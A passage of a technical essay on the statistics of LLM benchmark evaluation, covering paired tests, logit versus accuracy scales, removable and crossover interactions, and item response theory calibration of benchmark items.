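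A paired test can detect some gains that an unpaired test would miss. The model usually answers the same items before and after the intervention, so the researcher can use McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that this test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired one. The benefit depends on how many results change. According to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of question answering about videos, 200 items are enough to detect a 3.1-point gain if 2.5% of the results change, but only gains of at least 9.0 points if 20.5% change.

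Sampling several answers to each question also reduces noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

If the model answers each item only once, even a paired test can't show a significant gain on the very easy benchmark. The exact form of McNemar's test requires at least six changed results, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. A model that misses four of 200 items can correct at most four, so even a perfect score after the intervention would not be significant.

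### The same numbers across model sizes

The five rows of the table could also describe one benchmark and five models of increasing size. Suppose every item has a difficulty of 0 and the models have abilities of −4, −2, −0.5, 2 and 4 logits. An intervention that adds one logit to each model's ability would seem to do little for the smallest model, start working at the second, have its largest effect on the third and do almost nothing for the fifth.

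If ability rises by two logits for each tenfold increase in compute, the five models span a 10,000-fold range of compute, which few studies cover. A researcher who tests only the three smallest models would conclude that the technique emerges with scale, while one who tests only the three largest would conclude that strong models no longer need it.

Both could check this by changing the difficulty of the items. The smallest model should go from 50% to 73% on items four logits easier, and the largest should do the same on items four logits harder. If the gains still don't appear, the intervention's effect depends on model size.

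The same reasoning could explain part of the threshold that Wei and colleagues found for chain-of-thought prompting, at least where the smaller models' scores stayed flat.

Curvature probably explains some, but not all, of the results in Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). A scaffold is the software that organises a model's work, for instance by having it write a plan before it uses any tools. Starace tested three scaffolds with five models on two difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, and predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. When runs affected by a software fault are excluded, Claude Opus 4.7's best scaffold beat its worst by 3 points on the easier level and by 28 on the harder one.

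A ceiling on the easier level would produce this pattern. But Starace also used a logistic regression, which measures effects in log odds, to compare the models, and scaffold effects still varied significantly from model to model. So the item curve may explain the contrast between levels, but not all the differences between models. The baseline scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

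### Benchmark sensitivity and item difficulty

Ihle and Bynke's *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a sensor that works only within a certain range of capabilities. The formula for small shifts gives the width of that range. With a = 1, an item's sensitivity to ability gains is at least half its peak when ability is within about 1.8 logits of the item's difficulty, or when the success rate is between 15% and 85%. An item with a = 2 has twice the peak sensitivity but half the range.

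Scores near 0% or 100% are also less noisy, but not by enough to make up for their weaker response to changes in ability. On 200 equally hard items, the standard error of the score falls from 3.5 points at 50% accuracy to 0.9 at 1.8%, a factor of about 4, while the response to a small shift in ability falls by a factor of 14. As a result, the standard error of the ability estimate rises from 0.14 logits at 50% accuracy to 0.53 at 1.8%.

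A guessing floor further shrinks the gain at the lower end of the curve. With four-option questions, the one-logit shift would add 2.2 points to the very hard benchmark's score instead of 2.9.

When a benchmark mixes easy and hard items, a model's starting score doesn't determine how much the score will rise with ability. Suppose a model scores 50% on two benchmarks. On one, it has a 50% chance of solving each item. On the other, half the items are four logits above its ability and half are four logits below. A one-logit gain in ability adds 23 points to the first score and only 2 to the second. Converting the second benchmark's total scores to logits would give an apparent gain of 0.08 logits instead of 1.

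Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They write the score difference between two models as the difference at each difficulty level, averaged over the benchmark's items. Two models can therefore score nearly the same on one benchmark and very differently on another just because the two benchmarks have different mixes of item difficulty.

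Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks with a one-parameter logistic model and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least a tenth of the range with no items in it. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that developers often use to monitor training, the five largest gaps together covered half the range. They also prove that a benchmark can completely miss an improvement confined to such a gap, however many times the model being tested answers each item.

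This result applies to improvements confined to a narrow band of difficulty, which would be item-specific effects rather than general shifts in ability. In a logistic model, a general shift raises the chance of success on every item and has a sizeable effect across several logits of difficulty, so a narrow gap in item difficulty can't hide it. For general shifts, a small gap matters less than a shortage of items anywhere near the model's ability.

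### Averages that rank interventions differently

Many papers summarise an intervention by its mean accuracy gain over several benchmarks. This average gives the most weight to benchmarks where the model happens to start near 50%.

Suppose a model scores 2%, 50%, 90% and 98% on four benchmarks. Within each benchmark, all items are equally hard and have discrimination a = 1. Intervention A adds 0.8 logits on all four benchmarks. Intervention B adds 1.6 logits on the second and has no effect on the other three.

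| Starting accuracy | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3% | 2% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| 90% | 95.2% | 90% |
| 98% | 99.1% | 98% |
| Mean accuracy gain | 6.9 points | 8.3 points |
| Mean logit shift | 0.8 | 0.4 |

B has the higher mean accuracy gain, even though A produces twice the mean logit shift and does better on three of the four benchmarks. If all four benchmarks had started at 50%, A would have gained 19.0 points on average, and B would still have gained 8.3.

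Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025), in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*, describe the same conflict in medicine. In their hypothetical trial, one drug leads to the fewest bad outcomes overall, while another works better for 75% of patients and has the better average log odds ratio. They prove that the overall outcome rate and the average log odds ratio can favor different treatments only if each treatment works better for some patients. Two interventions that each add a constant number of logits everywhere would therefore rank the same on both averages. The disagreement in the example depends on B being narrow.

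Fitting an item response model doesn't automatically rank A first. In the Rasch model, if all language models answer the same items, each one's ability estimate depends only on how many it gets right. With equally many items in each benchmark, B therefore gets the higher estimate, a shift of 0.98 logits against A's 0.8. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) cites as an advantage of ability estimates that they account for item difficulty and discrimination, while accuracy treats all items equally. But difficulty alone can't change the order of two language models that answered the same items.

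But the fit for B would be poor. A shift of 0.98 logits predicts 73% on the second benchmark, where the model scores 83%, and it predicts gains on three benchmarks that didn't improve. A statistical model with item-specific effects can fit this pattern.

Uneven effects also occur in practice. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared two versions of a Llama model item by item. Of the 454 items that the older version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. On items that the older version nearly always got right, most of the reliable changes were for the worse. A single shift in ability cannot explain both the gains and the losses. Some of the difference is probably regression to the mean, since an item at 0% can only improve, and some items will have looked very easy or very hard partly by chance.

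Both averages are noisy too. With 200 items per benchmark, B's lead in mean accuracy is about one standard error and A's lead in mean logits is about 1.3 standard errors, so neither would be enough to rank the interventions with confidence.

### Four measures of the same gain

Researchers can report a gain as a difference in accuracy, a relative reduction in errors, an odds ratio or a difference in logits. The values below are for the one-logit shift on the five benchmarks.

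| Benchmark | Accuracy difference | Relative error reduction | Odds ratio | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2.9 points | 3% | 2.72 | 1 |
| Hard | 15.0 points | 17% | 2.72 | 1 |
| Medium | 24.5 points | 39% | 2.72 | 1 |
| Easy | 7.2 points | 60% | 2.72 | 1 |
| Very easy | 1.1 points | 63% | 2.72 | 1 |

The accuracy difference is the same for a rise from 1% to 2% as for a rise from 50% to 51%, because each adds one correct answer per hundred. For any fixed ability shift, the difference shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

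Relative error reduction is the accuracy gain divided by the starting error rate. It treats the step from 50% to 75% as equal to the step from 98% to 99%, because both halve the errors. Near 100% accuracy, a one-logit shift gives a nearly constant reduction of 63%, so the measure largely corrects for the ceiling. It doesn't correct for the floor, where nearly every answer is wrong and dividing by the error rate means dividing by almost 1. It also makes small losses near the ceiling look large, since a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the errors.

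*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how much fine-tuning makes a model misbehave. It divides the rise in each bad behaviour's rate by the most that rate could have risen, because raw differences aren't comparable between behaviours with different starting rates. But a one-logit rise still counts as 3% on this measure if the behaviour starts at 1.8%, and as 39% if it starts at 37.8%. Behaviours that are rare at the start will therefore tend to look resistant to fine-tuning. The paper also reports the raw rates, so readers can convert them to logits.

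The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so on either measure, tripling the odds counts as the same effect whatever the starting odds. Logit differences are better for averaging. If an intervention halves the odds on one benchmark and doubles them on another, the mean logit difference is zero, but the mean odds ratio is 1.25, which looks like a gain.

Both measures are unstable near 0% and 100% and undefined at exactly those scores. On a 200-item benchmark, going from one correct answer to two gains 0.70 logits, while going from 100 to 101 gains 0.02. On the very easy benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the one-logit shift runs from about −1 to 3. Equal effects in logits can be hard to distinguish from poorly measured ones. A similar issue arises in medicine, where researchers often regard risk differences as more variable between studies than odds ratios. Zhao, Slate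 and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, note the objection that tests for such variation are themselves more prone to reject the hypothesis of no variation when applied to risk differences.

The true limits of a benchmark may not be 0% and 100%. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that guessing raises the floor and that flaws in the dataset can put a perfect score out of reach. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a model that goes from 96% to 97% has removed half of its avoidable errors, although the standard calculation, which assumes a maximum of 100%, gives 25%.

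None of these measures is correct for every intervention. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a trial of blood-pressure drugs. The relative reduction in strokes was 40% both for patients at mild risk and for those at moderate risk, but the absolute reductions were 0.6 and 8 percentage points, and the odds ratios were 0.60 and 0.55.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) derives conditions under which a relative measure stays constant, and these conditions also apply to language models. Suppose a checking program corrects 40% of wrong answers, whatever the question. Relative error reduction is then 40% on every benchmark, and accuracy rises from 1.8% to 41% on the very hard one. In logits, this intervention would look far more effective on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. The logit is the natural scale for a rise in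 ability only if the logistic model describes the items well, which doesn't follow from scores lying between 0% and 100%.

Some gains differ between benchmarks whichever scale is used. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, trained two models to find restatements of mathematics problems, one on examples that a language model had written with the benchmark's own prompt and the other on examples that a computer algebra system had verified. The first scored 62% to the second's 17% on the benchmark's easy tier, but only 66% to 57% on real problems printed in two languages. Its advantage shrank by about 79% in points, 80% in logits and 60% in relative error reduction. The choice of measure can't explain a drop that appears on all three, so most of the advantage really was specific to the benchmark.

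### When raw accuracy is the right measure

The accuracy difference is the right measure if what matters is the number of tasks completed. If a company gives the model 1,000 tasks like those in each of the five benchmarks, the model will complete 29, 150, 245, 72 and 11 more of them after the same one-logit shift. The overall accuracy gain is also the average of the gains on each type of task, weighted by how common the type is. Colnet and colleagues note the same property for risk differences in medicine.

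By this standard, B is the better choice in the earlier example. With 1,000 tasks of each of the four types, A completes 277 more than before and B completes 332 more. If the interventions are prompting methods, the company can use B for the second type and A for the rest, and complete about 419 more.

This argument holds only if the benchmark's mix of tasks matches the company's and every completed task is worth the same. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives two cases where equal steps in accuracy have very unequal value. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of accuracy. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative.

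Long jobs are another exception. If a job consists of 100 independent steps and one mistake ruins it, raising success per step from 98.2% to 99.3% raises success on the whole job from 16% to 51%. The smallest accuracy gain in the table would then be the most valuable. The 24.5-point gain on the medium benchmark would make almost no difference, because a job of 100 such steps would almost always fail both before and after the gain.

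Raw gains also poorly predict how much an intervention will help the next model. Suppose the company switches to a model that is two logits stronger, and both interventions still add the same number of logits as before. The four benchmarks now start at 13%, 88%, 98.5% and 99.7%. A adds 4.8 points on average and B adds 2.3, so A now leads to more completed tasks than B, although it led to fewer with the old model.

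## Which interaction effects a change of scale can remove

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The simplest way to look for an interaction is a two-by-two table. For example, a developer might apply the same fine-tuning to a small model and a large one, and score each model on one benchmark before and after fine-tuning.

| | Without intervention | With intervention | Accuracy gain |
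|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Large model | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 10 points. It suggests the intervention works better on large models, but that conclusion depends on measuring success in percentage points.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose the items are equally hard, with a = 1 and no guessing. The fine-tuning tripled the odds of success for both models, so the interaction disappears in logits, but it reverses in log probability.

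| Scale | Small model's gain | Large model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15 points | 25 points |
| Logit | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Natural logarithm of the success probability | 0.92 | 0.41 |

All three scales put the four scores in the same order and differ only in the distances between them. An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, used an imaginary memory experiment to show psychologists that a bigger drop in recall need not mean faster forgetting. In the experiment, people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is bigger in one condition than in the other. Loftus drew four rising functions that could link the quality of the stored information to the probability of recall. Two of them kept the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it. Under all four, information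 was better in one condition than in the other and declined with time.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. The same increase in speed saves different amounts of time, though speed and travel time are both correct measures.

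Equal gains in accuracy can also correspond to unequal shifts in ability. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 45% to 55% are both 10 points, but the first is 1.21 logits and the second is 0.40. A researcher who finds no interaction in percentage points therefore can't conclude that the ability shifts were equal.

Loftus shows that if the curve only flattens, or only steepens, some interactions keep their direction whatever the curve's exact formula. This doesn't hold in general for an S-shaped curve, which does both. But a logistic curve without guessing steepens up to 50%. If a small model goes from 10% to 25% while a large one goes from 30% to 40%, the small model gained more points on a flatter part of the curve, so it must have gained more ability.

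### Crossovers

Now suppose the fine-tuning had harmed the small model.

| | Without intervention | With intervention | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Large model | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

An order-preserving change of scale can stretch or shrink these two changes, but it can't turn a fall into a rise. It therefore can't make them equal, and the interaction remains on every such scale. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction, because the lines cross when the scores are plotted.

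Lines can also cross when both models improve. If the small model goes from 20% to 80% and the large one from 40% to 60%, the small model overtakes the large one. No rescaling can remove this interaction, because the gap between the models changes sign. If the intervention added the same amount to both models on some scale, the gap on that scale would stay the same.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives an arithmetic rule for this. An interaction is removable if half the difference between the two gains is smaller than both the average effect of the intervention and the average effect of model size. In the first table, half the difference is 5 points and the average effects are 20 and 45, so the interaction is removable. In the crossover table, the average effects are 7.5 and 37.5 points, and the interaction isn't removable because half the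 difference is 17.5, which is larger than the intervention's average effect. The rule works because, ignoring signs, half the difference between two gains exceeds their average only if one gain is positive and the other negative.

They also show that the smallest of the three effects always depends on the scale, even when it isn't the interaction. In the crossover table, the smallest is the intervention's average effect of 7.5 points. In log probability, this average is zero, because the small model's success rate falls by a factor of 1.5 and the large model's rises by the same factor. Whether the intervention helps on average therefore depends on the scale, but it affects the two models differently on any scale.

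Many claims that a technique emerges with scale rest on results where the technique does nothing for the small model and a lot for the large one, so the plotted lines touch but don't cross. Loftus held that a change of scale can't remove such interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues classify them as borderline, because the argument requires an effect of exactly zero, and tests have little power to detect small effects near the floor or ceiling. A 200-item benchmark could easily miss a rise in the small model's true success rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, and if that rise were real, a change of scale could remove the interaction.

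Larger tables can contain interactions that no rescaling can remove, even when no lines cross. The percentages below come from an example by Loftus, relabeled here with interventions X and Y and three model sizes.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Intervention X | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Intervention Y | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Larger models do better in every row, and Y beats X in every column. Suppose there were a scale on which each intervention added a fixed amount, x or y, to every model's level (s, m or l for small, medium or large). The medium model with Y beats the large model with X, so y + m > x + l. The small model with X beats the medium model with no intervention, so x + s > m. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling x and m gives y + s > l. The small model with Y should therefore beat the large model with no intervention,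 but it scores 50% and the large model scores 55%. No such scale exists, so on every scale at least one intervention affects the three models unequally. Measurement theorists call this test double cancellation.

### Spurious interactions in simulations and published studies

In *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, Embretson (1996) used an item response model to derive the results expected from analysing total test scores in experiments with two or more crossed factors. The expected total scores often showed an interaction when there was none in ability, and they understated the interactions that did exist. The direction and size of the error depended on the test's difficulty.

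The models in the first table show the effect of item difficulty. The intervention still adds 1.10 logits to both, and only the items change.

| Items | Small model | Large model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 10% to 25% | 50% to 75% | 10 points in favor of the large model |
| 0.55 logits easier | 16% to 37% | 63% to 84% | none |
| 2.20 logits easier | 50% to 75% | 90% to 96% | 19 points in favor of the small model |

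Three researchers using different benchmarks could thus report that the intervention favors large models, favors small models or works equally well on both. Embretson assumes that the ability scale has equal units, which needs separate justification. But the researchers' conclusions could differ even if that assumption were false.

Embretson's results are expected values for very large samples. *Using the Graded Response Model to Control Spurious Interactions* (Morse, Johanson and Griffeth, 2012) instead examined error rates, using items with several ordered score levels, such as tasks with partial credit. Earlier simulations had covered only items scored right or wrong. With raw total scores, tests for an interaction gave too many false positives under some conditions. Rescaling the data with the graded response model, an item response model for ordered categories, reduced these false positives.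 So giving partial credit isn't enough to prevent spurious interactions in a benchmark.

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, examined what happens when researchers fit a straight-line model to outcomes scored 0 or 1. They generated 10,000 data sets for each combination of settings, with 250 to 1,000 observations in each data set. Two unrelated predictors affected the log odds of success, and there was never a true interaction between them. With b₀ as the log odds of success at average values of both predictors, and b₁ and b₂ as their effects, expanding the logistic curve gives a spurious interaction of about

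−b₀b₁b₂ / 8

in the success probability. The term vanishes at b₀ = 0, where success is 50% at average values. If both predictors help, it is negative on easy tasks and positive on hard ones, which matches the pattern in the table above. The formula is accurate only for modest effects near 50%.

With b₀ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1, the straight-line model gave false positives at about the intended 5% rate. With b₀ = 2, where success is 88% at average values, it gave far too many. A normal approximation puts the rate here at about 60% with 250 observations and 99% with 1,000. Larger samples make the problem worse because the model estimates the wrong quantity more precisely. Logistic regression kept the rate at 5% throughout, but the data came from a logistic model, so logistic regression was certain to have the right link function.

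Domingue and colleagues found the same problem with counts, scores cut off at a floor and scales with unequal units. They also cite a real example, a study of major depression by Coleman and colleagues. Genetic risk appeared to matter more for people who had experienced trauma when the study used a linear model, but there was no significant interaction when it used a logistic model.

Removable interactions are common in published work. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 significant two-by-two interactions. Only four (6%) were clear crossovers, while 20 were removable and 42 were borderline. For nearly half of the 66, the articles reported too few tests to classify the interaction, so the researchers judged it from a plot. The review covered one year of one journal, chosen because studies of ageing report many interactions,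 so the percentages may not apply to research on language models.

They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, plots of invented results along with a conclusion about an underlying mental process. Only four recognised that the removable interaction depended on the scale. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the issue.

### Two checks that need no link function

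Two checks can show that an intervention did more than shift a single ability. They assume only that one ability drives success and that no item curve falls as ability rises, so they still work when the curves aren't logistic, items differ in discrimination, or guessing occurs.

Let Pᵢ(θ) be the probability of success on item i at ability θ. A helpful intervention raises ability from θ to θ + δ, where δ > 0. Since no item curve falls as ability rises, Pᵢ(θ + δ) ≥ Pᵢ(θ) for every item, so the intervention can't lower the true success probability on any of them. If a model gets better at some items and worse at others, no single δ explains both changes.

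The other check compares two interventions, A and B, on the same base model. If A leaves the model with more ability than B does, A's success probability is at least as high as B's on every item. So if A is truly better on one item and B on another, a single ability can't explain both results. The check on harmful changes is the special case where B is no intervention.

An average of rising curves also rises, so both checks apply to whole benchmarks. In the earlier comparison, the broad intervention (A) added 0.8 logits on each of four benchmarks, while the narrow one (B) added 1.6 logits on the second benchmark and nothing elsewhere. They pass the first check because neither lowered any score, but they fail the second check because the lead changes between benchmarks. With 200 items per benchmark, B leads by 14 points (3.4 standard errors) on the second benchmark, and A leads by an average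 of 2.9 points (2.6 standard errors) on the other three.

The order of the items can change, unlike the order of the interventions. Suppose an intervention takes a model from 20% to 80% on one item and from 40% to 60% on another. The items' order reverses, but a single shift of one logit produces both gains if the items' discriminations are 2.8 and 0.8. The crossover rule for two models doesn't apply to two items or two benchmarks, because it requires all four scores to come from the same curve, and different items have different curves. With two benchmarks, only a gain on one and a loss on the other rules out a single shift.

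A violation has to appear in the true probabilities, not just in the observed answers, which are noisy. Even after a helpful intervention, a model that answers each item once will get some items wrong that it got right before. Suppose a researcher tests 200 items for losses and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% on one item, the researcher needs about 190 attempts at that item before the intervention and 190 after it. Sorting the items into a few groups in advance and testing the group averages takes fewer attempts. The researcher can also use one batch of attempts to find items that seem to have got worse, then retest only those with fresh attempts from both before and after the intervention. Fresh attempts also prevent regression to the mean from creating false losses.

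An item with a wrong answer key can also fail the checks. If stronger models generally do worse on it, the problem is probably the item rather than the intervention.

Passing the checks is weak evidence that an effect is general. An intervention that adds three logits on mathematics and 0.1 on everything else can pass them, because it never lowers a score. With only one model, measured before and after the intervention, any results in which no score drops are consistent with a single ability, because a rising curve can pass through any two rising points. Adding more models and interventions makes the test stricter, because all the model versions must then rank in the same order on every item.

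### Interventions that hurt small models and help large ones

Wei and colleagues found a crossover: instruction tuning harmed small models and helped large ones. If the losses were larger than chance would produce, no choice of score scale can make the benefit the same for every model.

Even so, one ability may be enough to describe the results. The intervention could have lowered ability in the small models and raised it in the large ones, which would be a real dependence on model size with no item-specific effects. To find out whether one ability is enough, the researcher has to look at groups of items within each model.

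Suppose the benchmark on which the small model fell from 30% to 20% has 500 factual questions and 500 formatting tasks. If the model got worse on both groups, a loss of ability can explain the result. But suppose it fell from 45% to 15% on the factual questions and rose from 15% to 25% on the formatting tasks. The overall scores would still be 30% and 20%, but both changes are too large to be chance. The model fails the first check, so explaining the result requires a second ability or item-specific effects.

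The same test should be applied to the large model, because its average can also rise while it gets worse on some groups of items. If one ability describes all four versions, they must also rank in the same order on every group of items. From lowest to highest, that order is the small model with the intervention, the small model without it, the large model without it, and the large model with it.

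### Removable interactions can be real

A removable interaction may still be real. In the first table, the large model may have gained more ability than the small one. The four scores can't establish this, because the gains are equal on one scale and unequal on another. To choose between these readings, a researcher needs either a different experiment or evidence for a particular scale.

A researcher who cares only about accuracy has nothing to resolve. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept reporting that one group's scores changed more than another's, but they object to treating that difference as a fact about the underlying process.

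Garcia-Marques and colleagues describe a removable interaction that persisted in a further experiment. Acheson, Postle and McDonald (2010) tested immediate memory for lists of words, varying whether the words sounded alike and whether they referred to concrete things. Both factors affected memory, and the interaction was smaller than either effect, so a rescaling could have removed it. The researchers then repeated the experiment while participants kept saying "the" aloud. The interaction remained, but the overall effect of similar sounds disappeared, so a rescaling could no longer account for the interaction.

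A similar design could work for language models. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend matching groups on their starting scores, which a developer can do by using an earlier checkpoint of the large model. Garcia-Marques and colleagues' advice on producing crossovers suggests choosing a checkpoint that starts just below the small model. Suppose the small model then improves from 42% to 50% on a benchmark, and the large one from 38% to 65% on the same items. If the differences are reliable, the lines cross, and the large model gained more on every order-preserving scale. This result would apply to the partly trained large model, and the finished one might respond differently.

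## Estimating item difficulty for language models

The examples so far assumed that each item's difficulty was known, but researchers have to estimate it from the answers of many models. Errors in these estimates carry over into any ability shift they measure later.

### From answers to difficulties

Calibration starts with a response matrix, which has a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. For any set of abilities and difficulties, the item response model gives a success probability P for each cell. The likelihood of the matrix is the product over all cells of

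P^u × (1 − P)^(1 − u)

where u is the 1 or 0 in the cell. A right answer contributes P and a wrong one contributes 1 − P. Multiplying the cells together relies on local independence. The best estimates are the values that make the likelihood as large as possible.

For two items under the Rasch model, the calculation fits on paper. Suppose 100 models answer both items.

| | Item 2 right | Item 2 wrong |
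|---|---|---|
| Item 1 right | 40 | 30 |
| Item 1 wrong | 10 | 20 |

The odds of success on an item are exp(θ − b). For a model of ability θ, the probability of solving only item 1, divided by the probability of solving only item 2, is therefore

exp(θ − b₁) / exp(θ − b₂) = exp(b₂ − b₁).

Ability cancels out, so the ratio is the same for weak and strong models. Here it is 30 to 10, which makes item 2 harder by ln 3, or 1.10 logits. The other 60 models solved both items or neither, so they give no information about the difference. With only 40 informative models, the standard error is 0.37 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. Statisticians call this method conditional maximum likelihood because it holds each model's total score fixed.

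*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) estimates difficulty with a quicker formula, minus the logit of the item's average score. In the example, 70% of models solved item 1 and 50% solved item 2, so the formula puts the items 0.85 logits apart instead of 1.10. The formula is exact only if all the models have the same ability. When abilities vary, averaging over models flattens the curve, just as averaging over items of unequal difficulty does. The formula therefore shrinks the distances between items, but it keeps them in the right order, which suits the paper's purpose of ranking models.

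The answers determine only the difference in difficulty between the two items, so the researcher has to choose a zero point. If the average difficulty is set to zero, item 1 has a difficulty of −0.55 and item 2 has 0.55. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations changes no success probability. Researchers often fix both the zero point and the unit by giving the abilities in a reference group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability shift of 0.5 is then half a standard deviation of that group, and the same shift would have a different value if the reference group had a different spread.

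With thousands of items, a computer has to search for the best values. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) alternates between updating the abilities with the item parameters fixed and updating the item parameters with the abilities fixed. This can end at a solution that isn't the best overall. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution and averages over it, so difficulties can be estimated without estimating each model's ability at the same time.

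To score a new model, the researcher holds the item parameters fixed and estimates only θ. Suppose a test has ten items like item 1 and ten like item 2. In the Rasch model, the estimate is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual one. A model that gets 10 of the 20 items right has an estimated ability of 0. If it gets 14 right after an intervention, the estimate rises by 0.91 logits, and this shift has a standard error of about 0.7.

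In the two-parameter model, each answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so two language models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu found a related pattern in MMLU's questions on government and politics. When they plotted ability against the average probability of the right answer, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. Weighting the average by discrimination almost eliminated the band.

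### Few models and many items

Human tests usually have thousands of test-takers, while benchmarks have far fewer models and far more items. Truong and colleagues had 172 models and 217,268 questions, and Zhou and colleagues had 12 models. Extra items make the estimate of a model's ability more precise, but do little to improve the difficulty estimate for any one item. In the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty estimated from N language models is at least 2/√N logits, even if their abilities are known exactly. That is 0.15 logits for 172 models and 0.58 for 12.

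Discrimination is harder to estimate. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models in the pool from the weaker ones, a step fits better than any smooth curve, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), when they calibrated eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. The researchers first dropped items that had no usable answers or the same result for every model, which left 5,067 of 5,255.

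They then split the models into random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of that discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

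Truong and colleagues used the Rasch model after finding that the two- and three-parameter models predicted held-out answers no better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch model on all eight of their benchmarks because the items' discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each. Both findings can be right, since discriminations can differ a lot and still be estimated too poorly to improve predictions.

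Giving every item the same discrimination or estimating each item's discrimination can distort the measured effect of an intervention. Suppose two items have true discriminations of 0.5 and 2, and the researcher treats both as 1. A one-unit increase in ability raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 on the first item and by 2 on the second, so a general effect looks item-specific. Badly estimated discriminations can cause the same mistake. For pools of one or two hundred language models, a two-parameter item response model with priors is a sensible compromise.

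The abilities of language models may also be clustered or skewed rather than normally distributed. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated answers based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that remained feasible could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. One of the four methods was a neural network of the type that Zhou and colleagues used, so the item parameters they estimated from 12 models may be unreliable.

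### Shorter tests from a calibrated item bank

A set of calibrated items, or item bank, lets researchers pick the most informative questions for each model. In the two-parameter model, an item's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is largest where the model has a 50% chance of success. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* describes an adaptive test that uses this formula to choose each item based on the answers so far. The item parameters came from 102 models on a public leaderboard, with a separate scale for each of six benchmarks.

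The researchers used a model's results on one benchmark to predict its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten items, the average error was 10.1 places for the adaptive test and 20.0 for accuracy on random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. The adaptive test also detected progress near a ceiling. Over the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, fluctuated around the same level, while ability estimated from 500 items chosen by the adaptive test kept rising.

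On three of the safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. This advantage faded as tests got longer. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Adaptive tests can bias the estimated effect of an intervention because they give the improved model harder items than the original. If the item bank overstates the difficulty of those harder items by 0.5 logits, the estimated ability shift will be 0.5 logits too large. When both versions answer the same items and are scored with the Rasch model, errors in the difficulties can make the estimated shift too large or too small, but they can't create a shift from equal scores.

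### Answer probabilities

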